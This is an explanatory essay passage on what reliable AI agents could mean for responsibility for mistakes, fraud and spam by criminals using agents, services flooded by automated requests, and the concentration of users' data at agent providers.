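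Responsibility for mistakes would still matter if agents were reliable. There would be fewer mistakes, but people would also stop watching, so the remaining ones would go further before anyone noticed. The case for holding developers responsible would also grow stronger. A developer that tells users to supervise its agent can fairly say that an unsupervised mistake is partly the user's fault. That defence would be much weaker if the developer had sold the agent on the promise that nobody needs to watch it. Deciding who is responsible requires reconstructing what happened, so the outcome of many cases may depend on whether the harness kept a full log.

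### Fraud and spam

An agent that can reliably fill in forms and answer emails can also do so for criminals. Criminals have already begun using coding agents. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000 in ransom.

Cheap agents could also make small frauds profitable. Suppose a scam requires a personal conversation and one target in 1,000 loses $500, so it earns an average of 50 cents per target. Paying a person $5 an hour to spend ten minutes on each target costs 83 cents, so the scam loses money. An attempt at a ShellBench task with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 19 cents. At that price the scam makes a profit, and the criminal can run it against a million people at once.

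Fraud also needs less reliability than honest errands do. A scammer whose agent fails nine times in ten can move on to the next target, but a customer suffers if the agent books the wrong flight even one time in ten. The relevant measure for the scammer is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while the customer needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Agents may therefore become useful for fraud before they become dependable assistants. Developers can refuse fraudulent requests and close suspicious accounts, but criminals can also run openly available models on their own computers.

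Agents could overwhelm some services without anyone breaking the law. Many systems work only because using them takes effort. When a job application takes an hour, most people apply for a few jobs that suit them, but with a reliable agent they might apply for 500. Customers could book four restaurants and cancel three, or request a quote from every plumber in the city. Businesses would respond with deposits, identity checks or their own agents to sort the requests. People who don't use agents would face the same obstacles and might find it harder to get noticed.

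### A few companies with access to everything

A personal agent becomes more useful as it gets access to more accounts. For the dentist errand, it needs the calendar, the email account and perhaps a payment card. An agent that also manages bills and travel will have most of its user's correspondence and financial records. Banks and email providers each hold part of this already, but an agent's provider could combine it all.

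Companies promise to limit their own access to users' data. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without having access to them, and Inc. Russia reports that Meta plans a version whose data even Meta couldn't read. That would be an improvement if outside experts could verify it. For now, Meta trains its models on users' conversations with Muse unless they switch this off, according to a guide cited in International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*. Meta says it removes critical identifying information before training.

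Settings are only useful if the company respects them. In November 2026, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company, claiming that it recorded the addresses of websites they visited after they had turned this tracking off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that one of them had used the browser to research medical conditions and legal strategies in child custody cases. No court has ruled on their claims.

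Greater reliability would probably increase this concentration. An agent that has learned its user's habits over two years makes fewer mistakes than a new one, so changing providers means accepting worse service for a while. Large providers can also get better access to shops. With OpenClaw, people can run the harness on their own machines, but most users still send their data to a company's model. Models that run entirely at home avoid this, but they would need to become nearly as reliable as the leading ones before many people chose them for errands that involve money.
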